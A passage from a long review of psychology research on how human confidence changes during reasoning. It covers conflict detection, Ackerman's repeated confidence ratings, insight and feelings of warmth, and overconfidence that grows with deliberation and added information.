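They conclude that people who give biased answers recognise, at least implicitly, that those answers are not fully justified. But they acknowledge a rival explanation, which they call the weighing view. On this view, a person might consider both the description and the group sizes, find the description more persuasive, and be less confident because the evidence pointed both ways. She would doubt her answer without sensing that she had made a mistake. A Bayesian would also be less sure when two pieces of evidence disagree than when they agree, whichever answer she chose.

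Bago and De Neys's data support this objection, because people who answered correctly had doubts too. On base-rate problems, when people kept their first answer, their initial confidence in it was 6.6 points lower than on control problems if the answer was right and 5.6 points lower if it was wrong. On syllogisms, the drop was 4.8 points for right answers and too small to distinguish reliably from zero for wrong ones. A drop that is about the same for right and wrong answers may show that someone noticed a conflict, but she can't use it to tell whether her answer is right.

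On the trick questions, by contrast, low confidence helped separate errors from correct answers. In the five-second experiment, Beucler and colleagues found average confidence of 72.1% in wrong first answers to distorted questions and 90.3% in correct answers to ordinary ones. People who noticed the distortion were 93.7% confident, so only those who missed it showed more doubt. The four-second experiment found a similar gap, with 70.7% for wrong answers and 87% for correct ones.

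But much of the drop in confidence on the trick questions came from people who later corrected themselves. People who kept a wrong answer usually had little doubt about it. Their confidence dropped much less, and in the five-second experiment the drop was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out "Don't know" responses. Bago and De Neys found a similar contrast on base-rate problems, where confidence dropped about 21 points for correct first answers that people later abandoned, compared with 5 to 7 points for answers they kept.

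People also doubted their answers far too little for the number of errors they made. In the first experiment by De Neys and colleagues, accuracy fell by 75 percentage points from control problems to conflict problems, while confidence fell by about 10. In the five-second experiment by Beucler and colleagues, people were more confident in their errors on the questions that fooled the most people. The four-second experiment showed no reliable effect of this kind.

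Doubt might still prompt people to reconsider their first answer, which would explain why large drops in confidence tend to come before changes of answer. In their three-stage model of when people think analytically, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) give this role to detecting conflict. But none of these experiments created doubt directly and then tested whether people changed their answers. A hard problem could both lower a person's first confidence rating and make her more likely to change her answer, without the low confidence causing the change.

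## Confidence ratings taken while people solve problems

Ackerman had people rate their confidence repeatedly as they worked on a problem, from their first answer to their final one. Her experiments are the best evidence that confidence builds up during problem solving.

### A rating every fifteen seconds

She reported two experiments in 2013. In the first, 44 undergraduates worked on 30 word puzzles. Each puzzle showed three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and people had to find a fourth word that goes with all of them ("apple"). A rating scale appeared after three seconds and then every 15 seconds, up to five times. People could type an answer whenever they liked, and then rated their confidence that it was correct. In the second experiment, 40 people did the same with 12 misleading problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Half the participants in each experiment also had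 a "don't know" button.

Ackerman grouped each person's answers by response time into four bands for the word puzzles and three for the misleading problems. She then compared the ratings using analysis of variance, which compares a difference with the scatter around it. Final ratings were higher than first ratings, but slow answers got lower final ratings than quick ones.

| | Word puzzles | Misleading problems |
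|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 40 |
| Participants with a first rating in every time band | 26 | 20 |
| Test of the rise from first to final rating | F(1, 24) = 90.78 | F(1, 18) = 95.80 |
| Average rise implied by that test | about 27 points | about 55 points |
| Test of the difference in final rating between time bands | F(3, 126) = 136.49 | F(2, 76) = 60.37 |

If there were no real differences, results this extreme would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. If people's average rises follow a bell curve, the tests also imply that about 97% of the 26 people in the first experiment and 99% of the 20 in the second ended with higher average ratings than they began with.

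The tests of the rise in confidence leave out 18 people in the first experiment and 20 in the second because they had no first rating in at least one time band. People could leave a rating scale blank, and could no longer use it once the next one appeared. Someone who sees the answer at once may type it without first rating their confidence. If many of the missing ratings come from problems solved this way, the tests exaggerate the rise, because confidence that starts high has little room to grow.

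Some of the rise may also have come from people finding an answer, rather than gaining support for one they already had. The first rating scale appeared before most people could have finished reading a problem like the bat and the ball. This may be one reason ratings rose twice as far on the misleading problems, which take longer to read than the three-word problems.

Each point on Ackerman's confidence curves is an average over several problems and many people. In every time band, average confidence ended higher than it started. The curves would look much the same if each person's confidence had jumped at a different moment, or if it had fallen in a minority of cases. In the slowest band of her 2014 data, average confidence started low and stayed low for most of the time people spent working. Ackerman notes that it didn't drop below its starting point, but the average could have stayed level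 while one person went from 10 to 40 and back and another went from 40 to 10 and back.

These experiments are strong evidence that confidence rises from start to finish, at least in people's averages, but they provide little evidence about whether it rises at every step.

### Why slow answers get lower confidence

People are less confident in answers that take them longer, which wouldn't happen if they stopped at a fixed confidence target. In *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), Ackerman proposes that people lower their target as they go. In her model, people stop when their confidence meets this falling target, much as in a drift-diffusion model with collapsing bounds, or when they reach a time limit, even if they are still unsure.

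Suppose the target starts at 80% and falls by 10 points every 15 seconds, while confidence rises by 5 points in the same time. Someone who starts at 85% answers immediately. Someone who starts at 60% answers after 20 seconds with 67% confidence, and someone who starts at 30% answers after 50 seconds with 47%. Nobody's confidence falls, yet the slowest answer gets the lowest rating. If a fourth person's confidence stays at 10%, the target would take 105 seconds to fall that far, so a 75-second time limit would stop her first.

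The "don't know" button tested whether people give low-confidence answers only because an experiment forces them to answer. In the word-puzzle experiment, 19 of the 22 people who had the button used it, after an average of 57 seconds. But they still submitted low-confidence answers after thinking for a long time.

In the same group, first ratings averaged 33 for answers in the second-fastest band, and people kept thinking. Final ratings in the slowest band also averaged 33, but people submitted those answers. Ackerman takes this as evidence that people later accept a level of confidence they reject early on. However, the average first rating could come from a few people with a promising answer and many with none. Those with no answer had nothing to submit, so they weren't necessarily waiting for higher confidence.

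Another explanation for the link between time and confidence is that people may take their own slowness as a sign that a problem is hard, just as they seem to take fluency as a sign that a first answer is right. Ackerman accepts that this happens, but argues that if people judged by effort alone, the link would be very strong, whereas typical correlations are moderate (−0.42 in one study she cites). That argument isn't decisive, because the correlation would also be moderate if people judged by effort alone but gauged their effort imprecisely.

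Differences in difficulty could also explain much of the link. In Ackerman's data, a low first rating predicted both a long solving time and low final confidence. People may start hard problems with low confidence, take longer on them and finish with low confidence, even if nobody's target changes.

The shape of the relationship between confidence and time might help decide between these accounts. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov write in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving* that only the Diminishing Criterion Model predicts a curve rather than a straight line. But when Ackerman plotted confidence against time in the first of her 2026 experiments, she remarked that the lines were almost straight.

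### Deciding to give up

A person who is making no progress can also give up. In 2026 Ackerman added a third stopping rule to the model, a level of confidence below which people abandon a question. She tested it in three experiments with 596 people in total. In the first two, people solved multiple-choice analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?". The third was a new analysis of an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions. Everyone chose an answer and rated their confidence in it. Two control groups had to submit every answer, but the others could opt out, for example by clicking "I don't know".

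For the analogies, people were less confident in submitted answers that had taken them longer, with average correlations between −0.29 and −0.46. Their confidence in the answers they withheld was not reliably related to time. Average confidence in withheld answers was 30% to 39% when the scale started at zero, and 43% to 47% when it started at 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. Ackerman concluded that as people spend longer on a problem, they require less confidence to submit an answer but keep the same threshold for giving up.

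The evidence for a constant threshold is weaker than expected from the number of participants. Many participants rarely or never opted out, so the combined analysis includes only 315 people. Its test for a flat relationship rules out only average slopes steeper than about 0.3 in either direction.

On the general-knowledge questions, people were about as confident in slow answers as in quick ones. Average correlations between time and confidence ranged from 0.01 to 0.11 for submitted answers, rather than being negative as usual. Ackerman notes that researchers have tried to explain why only some tasks produce a negative link, but their results have been inconsistent.

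One group in the second experiment could earn a bonus for solving more analogies per minute. They took 11.0 seconds per problem, compared with 13.9 in the control group, but their average confidence was nearly the same (76.3% and 77.2%), and their accuracy was not reliably lower. If confidence grows steadily with time, spending a fifth less time thinking should have lowered their confidence. They may have worked faster instead of stopping sooner, or the control group's extra seconds may have added little.

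People gave only one rating per question in these experiments, so the results can't show whether confidence fell to the threshold before someone gave up or had been below it all along. Either way, low confidence can save time by prompting a person to move on. But if people abandon the problems on which their confidence fails to grow, and researchers study only submitted answers, confidence will appear to rise more than it did across all the problems they tried. This selection effect can't explain the whole rise in Ackerman's 2013 data, because ratings also rose in the groups without a "don't know" button.

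### Sudden solutions

Ackerman says it is widely agreed that people accumulate confidence as they think, and she cites four works in support. One of them is Metcalfe and Wiebe's study, but its best-known result is that on some problems people feel hardly any closer to the solution until they find it.

Psychologists call such a sudden solution an insight. In one of the puzzles that Metcalfe and Wiebe used, a prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes, and the solver has to explain how. Most people imagine him cutting across the rope, which wouldn't help. The solution is to split it lengthwise, and someone who hasn't thought of this has no partial answer to build on.

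In an earlier study, from 1986, Janet Metcalfe had people rate their warmth (how close they felt to a solution) every 10 seconds while they worked on insight puzzles and anagrams. On 78% of the problems they solved correctly, warmth rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the solution came. Warmth tended to rise more gradually before wrong answers, so a steady feeling of progress on these problems was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

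The rules of the experiments may have contributed to this pattern. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, explain that people in the early warmth studies had to be fully confident before they could give an answer. People with a doubtful answer therefore had to persuade themselves that it was good enough, and their warmth ratings may have risen as they did so.

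The 1986 study didn't include routine problems, so Metcalfe and Wiebe compared insight and routine problems directly. In their first experiment, 26 people worked on five insight problems and five solvable in steps, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with four containers. In the second, 73 students worked on insight problems and school algebra. Many people solved too few problems, or solved them too quickly to give enough ratings, which left 19 people with usable data in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

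Warmth rose more before solutions to routine problems than before solutions to insight problems, but the difference was modest. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured it with a correlation called gamma, which averaged between 0.23 and 0.26 in the first experiment and between 0.32 and 0.35 in the second, depending on how they calculated the rise. If each routine problem is paired with each insight problem that the same person solved, and ties are left out, a gamma of 0.23 means that warmth rose more on the routine problem in about 62% of pairs, and a gamma of 0.35 means about 68%.

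Metcalfe and Wiebe also plotted the ratings from the second experiment at 60, 45, 30 and 15 seconds before each correct solution. Counting back from the solution avoids the false smoothness that comes from averaging people who solve a problem at different times. Ratings still climbed gradually for algebra, and hardly at all for insight problems. But the plots show the spread of ratings at each time without linking ratings from the same person, so they can't show how often a person's warmth ratings fell.

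The choice of problems was another weakness. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem, and proposed using the warmth pattern itself as the definition in future. Insight problems would then show the flat pattern by definition, and it would still be unclear which problems produce it. In one of their insight problems, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver has to say when they cover half of it. The answer is day 59, although many people say day 30. Ackerman included a version of this puzzle among her misleading problems, on which average ratings rose by about 55 points.

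### What later measurements found

Insight problems and algebra differ in many ways, including difficulty and the number of steps. Hedne and colleagues avoided these differences by using only one kind of problem. They showed 51 students 32 short films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how each trick was done. Students rated their warmth between showings, then said whether the solution had come to them in an "Aha!" moment.

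The researchers compared the first warmth rating with the second-to-last, to exclude ratings that people might have given after finding the solution. On a scale from 1 to 100, warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before insights and 0.3 points before other solutions, a difference well within chance. So warmth didn't rise gradually even before solutions that didn't feel like insights. When the researchers included the last rating, the average increases were 12.9 and 11.7 points, which suggests that most of the rise came near the end for both kinds of solution.

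The changes in warmth averaged close to zero, with standard deviations of about 23 points for insights and 20 for other solutions. Unless the changes were distributed very unevenly, warmth must have fallen in many cases, perhaps nearly half.

The comparison needed trials with three or four warmth ratings, so Hedne and colleagues had to leave out about 70% of all trials. With so few ratings for each trick, they could have missed a gradual rise between two ratings.

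In *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, Laukkonen and Tangen (2018) tested whether a sudden jump in warmth and a reported "Aha!" moment identify the same solutions. They gave 80 students 20 insight problems and asked for warmth ratings every 10 seconds. Of the 631 correct solutions to unfamiliar problems, only 180 took long enough for two or more ratings, so the warmth data mostly describe the slower solutions.

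Across these solutions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.08, and Laukkonen and Tangen concluded that the measures agree little or not at all. However, people reported an insight for 75.6% of solutions without a prior rise in warmth and for 50.8% of those with one. Unless one of these groups was very small, these percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.25, which would mean somewhat more agreement.

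The two measures can disagree when a person feels she is making progress with the wrong approach, then suddenly sees that it is wrong and finds the solution another way. Her warmth rises gradually, but the rise does not reflect progress toward the solution, which still comes as a surprise.

Laukkonen and Tangen suggested measuring progress with a dynamometer, a device that records how hard someone squeezes it. People would squeeze harder as they felt closer to a solution, and as hard as they could at an "Aha!" moment. Laukkonen's laboratory later tried this with 60 students, taking ten readings a second. Three raters judged how steeply each person's grip had tightened before the solution. They rated the tightening steepest on analytic problems, less steep on insight problems, and least steep on three-word puzzles like Ackerman's.

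This finding and the rise of about 27 points that Ackerman found on such puzzles can both hold if most of the rise comes when people reach an answer. Her final rating came after they had an answer, while the raters judged the grip before then.

The grip readings also supported Metcalfe's early finding about errors. For insight problems and word puzzles combined, answers were less likely to be right when the build-up was steeper. For analytic problems, the build-up had no reliable relationship with accuracy. How closely a feeling of progress tracks real progress therefore seems to depend on the kind of problem. This may be because people solving a problem in steps can check how many remain, which isn't possible when waiting for an idea.

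### False insights

Sudden solutions usually come with high confidence, and they are right more often than other solutions. In the magic-trick experiment, 57% of the solutions that came as insights were correct, compared with 37% of the others. The students also rated their confidence higher for insights, at an average of 78 compared with 69, even though the researchers had deliberately not mentioned confidence when they described an "Aha!" moment.

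But 121 of the 281 insights were wrong, and students rated their confidence in these at 74 on average, the same as for correct solutions reached without insight. Their confidence in correct insights averaged slightly higher, at 81, so it helped somewhat to tell right insights from wrong ones. When Hedne and colleagues analysed each student separately, however, confidence didn't reliably distinguish right from wrong insights, though it did for other solutions. The difference in how well it distinguished them wasn't statistically significant between the two kinds of solution.

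False insights were also harder to give up. After writing down a solution, students saw four possible explanations of the trick, one of which was correct. When their own solution was wrong, they reported picking the option most similar to it 63% of the time if it had come as an insight and 51% of the time if it hadn't. A jump in confidence can therefore lead people to keep a wrong answer even when they are shown the right one.

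Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found in *The illusion of insight* that warning people in detail about false "Aha!" moments made these moments less common but didn't eliminate them.

### Whether asking for ratings changes the reasoning

Most of these experiments interrupt people to ask for ratings, and the interruptions might change how they think. Double and Birney (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* and found that the effects vary in size and direction.

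In one of Double and Birney's experiments, students took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Students who rated their confidence after each item did better than those who gave no ratings. In a second experiment, with older adults, giving ratings improved the performance of people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened the performance of people who were not, even after the researchers allowed for differences in reasoning ability. In a later study, the effect was weaker when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". Double and Birney suggest that the word "confident" reminds people of what they already believe about their own abilities.

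Other studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Rating confidence made no difference to performance on general-knowledge questions. Industry managers scored lower on the pattern test in a study that asked for ratings than in one that didn't. People making simple perceptual choices took longer when they also had to rate their confidence.

Thinking aloud is an alternative to ratings. In an analysis of 94 studies that Double and Birney describe, people who just voiced their thoughts performed about as well as those who worked in silence, while people who had to explain their thoughts performed better. But even just voicing thoughts can affect performance. In one study, it raised older adults' scores on the pattern test by the equivalent of 11 IQ points.

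Ackerman's participants performed much like people in an earlier experiment who had solved the same kinds of problems without intermediate ratings. This suggests that giving the ratings did little to change people's answers. But as Double and Birney point out, the comparison is between separate experiments, and a better test would randomly assign people to give ratings or not.

Even a randomised test could compare only solving times, answers and final confidence. It could not rule out that the ratings changed how confidence moved, because there is no record of how confidence moved in people who gave no ratings along the way. Double and Birney describe a result that makes this a real concern. People who rated their confidence throughout a reasoning test were worse at estimating their performance afterwards, and their estimates stayed closer to the predictions they had made before the test.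 If the ratings drew their attention to their beliefs about their own ability and away from their performance, a rating in the middle of a problem may partly reflect how good someone thinks they are at such problems.

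## When long deliberation raises confidence more than accuracy

The puzzles in those experiments took people a minute or two, and no new information arrived while they worked. Doctors, investors and intelligence analysts often spend far longer on a case and learn more about it as they go. To study this, psychologists have given people a case in instalments, asked for a new judgment after each one, and compared confidence with accuracy at every stage.

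An ideal reasoner's average confidence in the leading answer also rises as she gets useful evidence, but her accuracy rises by the same amount. In these studies, people's accuracy rose much less than their confidence, or not at all.

### Judging the same case several times

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp had 32 people, from undergraduates to practising clinical psychologists, read about a young man's life in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about him and rated their confidence. Average confidence rose from 33% after the first part to 39%, 46% and then 53%. Accuracy was 26%, 23%, 28% and 28%, compared with 20% for guessing.

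Although the average was steady, people changed about 13 of their 25 answers after the second part, 11 after the third and 8 after the last, so their confidence in many answers probably fell along the way.

Paul Slovic described a similar study of eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races, in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for CIA analysts from the Center for the Study of Intelligence, explains the procedure. From a list of 88 facts about a horse and its past races, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record, each handicapper picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 most useful. They then predicted the first five horses in each of 40 disguised past races, once with each number of facts.

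In *Additional information*, Collins reports that with five facts, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. With 40 facts, they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence rose to over 30%. All eight became more confident, but only two became more accurate, while three stayed about the same and three got worse.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. In one, people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They saw six statistics about each team at first and six more at each of four later stages. The figures in the table come from psychologist Art Markman's description of this study in *More information makes you more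 confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011).

| Task | Accuracy at first stage | Accuracy at last stage | Confidence at first stage | Confidence at last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a young man's life | 26% | 28% | 33% | 53% |
| Winners of horse races | 17% | 17% | 19% | over 30% |
| Winners of football games | 63% | 67% | 68% | 79% |

Overconfidence grew from 7 to 25 percentage points among Oskamp's judges, from 2 to more than 13 among the handicappers, and from 5 to 12 among the football experts.

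Eight handicappers judging 40 races made only 320 predictions at each stage, too few to reliably detect an improvement of two or three percentage points. A gain in accuracy as large as the rise in their confidence would probably have shown. The handicappers also received the facts they had ranked most useful first, so they had reason to expect later facts to help less, but their confidence kept rising.

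Because all these figures are averages, they can't reveal how often someone's confidence in a single prediction fell.

### Why extra information may not help

The handicappers' accuracy may have stayed flat partly because they couldn't combine so many facts reliably. When Slovic had them judge races a second time with the same information, their rankings often changed, and they were less consistent when they had more facts. A person who weighs 40 facts differently each time adds random error to her judgments, which can cancel out the benefit of the extra facts.

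Tsai and colleagues suggest that when people judge how confident to be, they don't allow for limits on how much information they can use. If so, a handicapper with 40 facts may feel as sure as someone who could make full use of them.

People also tend to overestimate how many facts they use. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities, then explained how much weight they had given each piece of information. A statistical model of their predictions described their method more accurately than they did. In studies like this, experts usually think they have considered many factors when a few determine most of their judgments. The Center suggests that additional details raise confidence because the conclusion seems to rest on a lot of data, even if most of it had no effect on the conclusion.

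Extra information can make judgments worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict the winners of professional basketball games from statistics such as the halftime score. Half also saw the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, but it made participants less accurate because they relied less on the statistics. Some errors came from betting on familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

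Hall and colleagues compared separate groups, so they didn't observe anyone's confidence changing. But a fan who saw the statistics first and the names later would presumably have become more confident and less accurate.

Thinking about details can have a similar effect without any new information. The dissertation *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports that people who thought about details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to the most predictive information. This is probably because less useful details were then easier to remember, so people included them in their forecasts. Thinking about details made only some predictions worse.

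These findings help explain why accuracy stays level. They only partly explain why confidence rises, because people who use new facts badly could also become less sure when those facts conflict.

### Finding reasons for the favoured answer

People may become surer because they look mainly for reasons that support the answer they already prefer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants listed every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. They then chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct.

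In the answers of 62 people, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen option (a correlation of 0.66) and, less closely, with the strength of the first reason against the rejected option (0.39). But confidence was practically unrelated to the strength of reasons for the rejected option (0.00) or against the chosen one (−0.02). If people had weighed both sides equally, reasons against their answer should have lowered their confidence about as much as reasons for it raised it.

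Koriat and colleagues couldn't tell when the bias arose. People might start by searching their memories evenly, but quickly come to prefer one answer and then look for support for it. Or they might gather reasons evenly but neglect the opposing ones when they judge their confidence. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since asking for the probability that the chosen answer was wrong might have drawn more attention to the reasons against it.

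The urn example can show how a one-sided search affects confidence. Suppose a person is choosing between two answers, and each reason that comes to mind favors the right one 60% of the time, like a single ball. She adopts the answer her first reason supports, and afterwards recalls only reasons that agree with it. If she treats them as a fair sample, her confidence rises from 60% after the first reason to 69%, 77%, 84% and 88% after the next four. She is still right only 60% of the time, because her answer depends entirely on the first reason.

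If she had recalled five reasons impartially and gone with the majority, she would have been right 68% of the time, and her average confidence would also have ended at 68%. Her confidence in the leading answer would have risen with every new reason in only 9% of cases, when all five agreed, whereas in a one-sided search it always rises with every new reason. When individual reasons are this weak, confidence that only rises is more typical of a biased search than of a fair one.

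### Reading new information in favour of the leader

A person can consider all the facts and still misread them in favor of the option she currently prefers. J. Edward Russo and his colleagues call this predecisional distortion because it happens before she chooses.

In *Predecisional Distortion of Product Information*, Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998) asked people to choose between two products after reading about one feature at a time. After each feature, participants rated how strongly it favoured one product or the other, and said which product was ahead overall. A control group rated the features in a way that kept an overall favourite from emerging. Compared with this group, people making a choice rated features as more favourable to whichever product was already ahead, even though they had started with no preference.

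Even small distortions add up. Suppose someone is 60% confident in an option and then reads ten neutral facts. She reads each as slight support for that option and adds 0.1 to its log-odds. Her confidence rises to 80%, although she has learned nothing relevant. With the same distortion, her confidence would still rise if each fact favoured the other option by less than 0.1.

Russo discusses what this means for probability theory in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, an article in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019). Bayes' rule requires a person to judge how strongly a new fact counts for or against a claim, independently of how probable she already thinks the claim is. Textbooks usually illustrate the rule with coloured balls from an urn, whose colour is clear whatever a person expects, but most real evidence leaves more room for interpretation.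 Russo also notes that people are unaware of distorting information, and that presenting all the information at once only partly reduces the distortion.

Differences in taste could produce a similar pattern. Someone who cares about comfort may prefer one backpack for its padded straps and then rate its wide belt as a strong advantage. Her rating of the belt favours the backpack she already prefers, even though she hasn't distorted anything.

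To rule this out, researchers have changed the order of the facts, which changes the early leader without changing anyone's tastes. Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, began with a fact that favoured the option each person had earlier judged to be worse. Many participants then chose that option because they distorted the later facts in its favour. DeKay, Stone and Miller (2011) also changed the order of information, using risky options with different probabilities and payoffs, and found that early facts influenced the final choice partly by changing how people read later ones. These experiments make it likely that distortion affects the choice itself, as well as how people feel about it.

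Studies that trace only the option a person finally chooses are less convincing. In *Bias at the racetrack* (2004), people read about the horses in a simulated race and rated each horse's chance of winning three times before they bet and once afterwards. Ratings of the horse they eventually chose rose both before and after the bet, even when they didn't expect to bet. But as the urn example showed, some rise before the bet is inevitable, because people tend to choose a horse whose ratings have gone up.

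### Making the whole case fit together

People interpret new facts to fit their preferred conclusion, and they may also revise their views on earlier facts until nearly everything supports it. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon (1999) studied this in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. Participants judged a lawsuit in which a company sued an investor over a damaging message on an internet bulletin board. The case raised several separate issues, including whether the message was true, whether it had caused the company's losses, and whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

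Before reading about the case, people rated arguments on each of these issues separately, and their views on one issue were only weakly related to their views on another. After they had read the case and reached a verdict, their views were much more consistent with one another. On issue after issue, they had moved towards the side they decided for, whether the company or the investor. The evidence was balanced enough to divide participants over the verdict, but most were very confident.

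In a follow-up, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) found that people's views began to shift before they had committed to a verdict, so the shifts were not just attempts to justify a decision they had already made.

Holyoak and Simon explain these shifts with a network in which beliefs that fit together strengthen each other and beliefs that conflict weaken each other. Arguments affect the emerging verdict, which in turn affects belief in the arguments. The network makes many small adjustments until it settles, which would produce a gradual rise in confidence. The experiments measured people's views at only a few moments, so the gradual rise is a prediction of the model rather than an observed result.

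Suppose a case has six independent issues, each as informative as one ball from the urn. If the first four favour the company and the last two favour the investor, the company's lead of two justifies 69% confidence. If someone gradually changes her mind about the fifth issue and then the sixth, only because they don't fit with the rest, her confidence will rise from 69% to 84% and then 92%. She will feel that six separate arguments agree, but two of them agree only because of the other four.

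It is sometimes rational to interpret one issue in light of another. If the investor had a motive to lie, for example, his message is more likely to be false. But whether he lied has no bearing on whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. Even when two issues are connected, someone who uses the first to interpret the second can't then count the second as independent support for the first.

### Arguing against one's own answer

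If people neglect reasons against their answers, asking them for those reasons should make them less overconfident. Koriat and colleagues had 68 people answer ten questions in the usual way and ten others after listing reasons on both sides. Listing reasons lowered their average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%, while their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, fell from 9.1 points to 2.8.

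Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice might have improved their calibration. In a second experiment, with 200 people, the researchers found no sign that practice alone did so. These participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reason written after choosing | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
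|---|---|---|
| In favour | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a reason in favour of an answer made almost no difference, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. Calibration reliably improved only when people wrote a reason against the answer, and even then the fall in average overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance.

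Participants also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for opposing reasons because they wrote only or mostly supporting ones, although the improvement in calibration remained significant when they were included. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one, which may be why it helped so little.

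*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) points out that later researchers had trouble repeating the main result. Some of them doubt that neglected evidence causes overconfidence at all. They argue that experimenters choose unusually tricky questions, and that random error in people's ratings can make well-calibrated judgments look overconfident.

The handicappers judged the same races at every stage, so tricky questions are a poor explanation for the growth in their overconfidence. If the races had been unusually hard to predict, the handicappers should have been very overconfident from the beginning, but with five facts their confidence differed from their accuracy by only two points.

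Sieck and colleagues tried another way to make people consider the option they had rejected. In their model, a person picks the more familiar option, searches her memory for an explanation for why it is true, and becomes confident if the explanation seems good. She hardly considers whether she could explain the other option equally well. The researchers therefore asked people to judge the probability of each option separately, as if they had seen only that one. This reduced confidence and overconfidence in two experiments.

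Just asking people how confident they are doesn't have the same effect. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) had 200 people say how much they liked various paintings on a scale from −10 to 10, and asked half of them to rate their confidence after each answer. Those who rated their confidence gave more extreme answers, typically about 5.1 points from the middle of the scale compared with 4.7 for the others. Rating their confidence also made people agree or disagree more strongly with general statements about society, but it made their estimates of the age of paintings less extreme. Asking people to think about their confidence may therefore strengthen an opinion, while asking them for opposing reasons gives them something specific to weigh against it.

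### When more information reduces overconfidence

More information can reduce overconfidence. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for a range that had a 90% chance of containing an unknown number. As usual, the ranges were too narrow. With more information, people made more accurate predictions and gave wider ranges, and both changes reduced overconfidence.

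For an ideal reasoner, more information narrows the range on average. The wider ranges suggest that people with little information had been much too sure, perhaps because a few facts can easily point in the same direction. With more facts, people are more likely to notice a conflict. The Center for the Study of Intelligence also says that additional information can lower an analyst's confidence, particularly if it contradicts what she already has. Asking for a range may help too, because it makes people think about how far off they could be.

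People can also make good use of extra evidence when it is easy to combine. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, showed 220 people sets of mixed objects on a screen and asked which type was the most common. They randomly assigned people to see each set two, five or eight times, for four seconds each time. People who saw each set more times were more confident and more accurate. Accuracy rose by about 1.7 percentage points per extra view on average, although people with eight views did no better than those with five.

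Average confidence in this experiment was 63%, slightly below the average accuracy of 68%, so a rise in confidence with more views was at least partly justified. Each view was another look at the same objects, whereas a handicapper had to weigh a jockey's record against the days since a horse's last race.

### What accurate forecasters do

Haran, Ritov and Mellers wanted to know which people gather enough information before making up their minds. They measured actively open-minded thinking, which includes weighing new evidence against a favoured belief, spending enough time on a problem, and considering other people's opinions. In their questionnaire, people rated how far they agreed with seven statements. Agreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", for example, lowered their score.

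In their first experiment, 183 people could look at the objects as many times as they liked. Those who scored higher on open-mindedness looked more often and judged more accurately. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of views, and open-mindedness no longer predicted accuracy. The open-minded participants apparently did better in the first experiment because they collected more evidence, not because they used it better. But nobody had a favourite answer before seeing the objects, so the task gave open-minded participants little opportunity to show that they could abandon one.

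In a third experiment, 200 people predicted the winners of ten professional football games from a past season. Before each prediction, they could request up to ten facts about the teams. More open-minded people again requested more facts. People who requested more facts were more accurate on the six games that the team with the better record won, but less accurate on the other four, because most of the facts for those games favored the losing team.

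On average, participants were 71% confident and right 57% of the time. Some of this overconfidence may have been bad luck, because everyone predicted the same ten games, and someone who always picked the team with the better record would have been right about only 60% of them. Such a person could have reasoned well, become more confident as the facts came in, and still been wrong about a particular game.

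These experiments can't show whether open-minded people's estimates changed direction, because participants gave only one estimate for each question, after they had finished gathering information.

Forecasting tournaments provide better records because people can revise their probabilities for months as news arrives. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that forecasters of world events who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. Long deliberation can therefore accompany better judgment, at least when people keep looking for new information.

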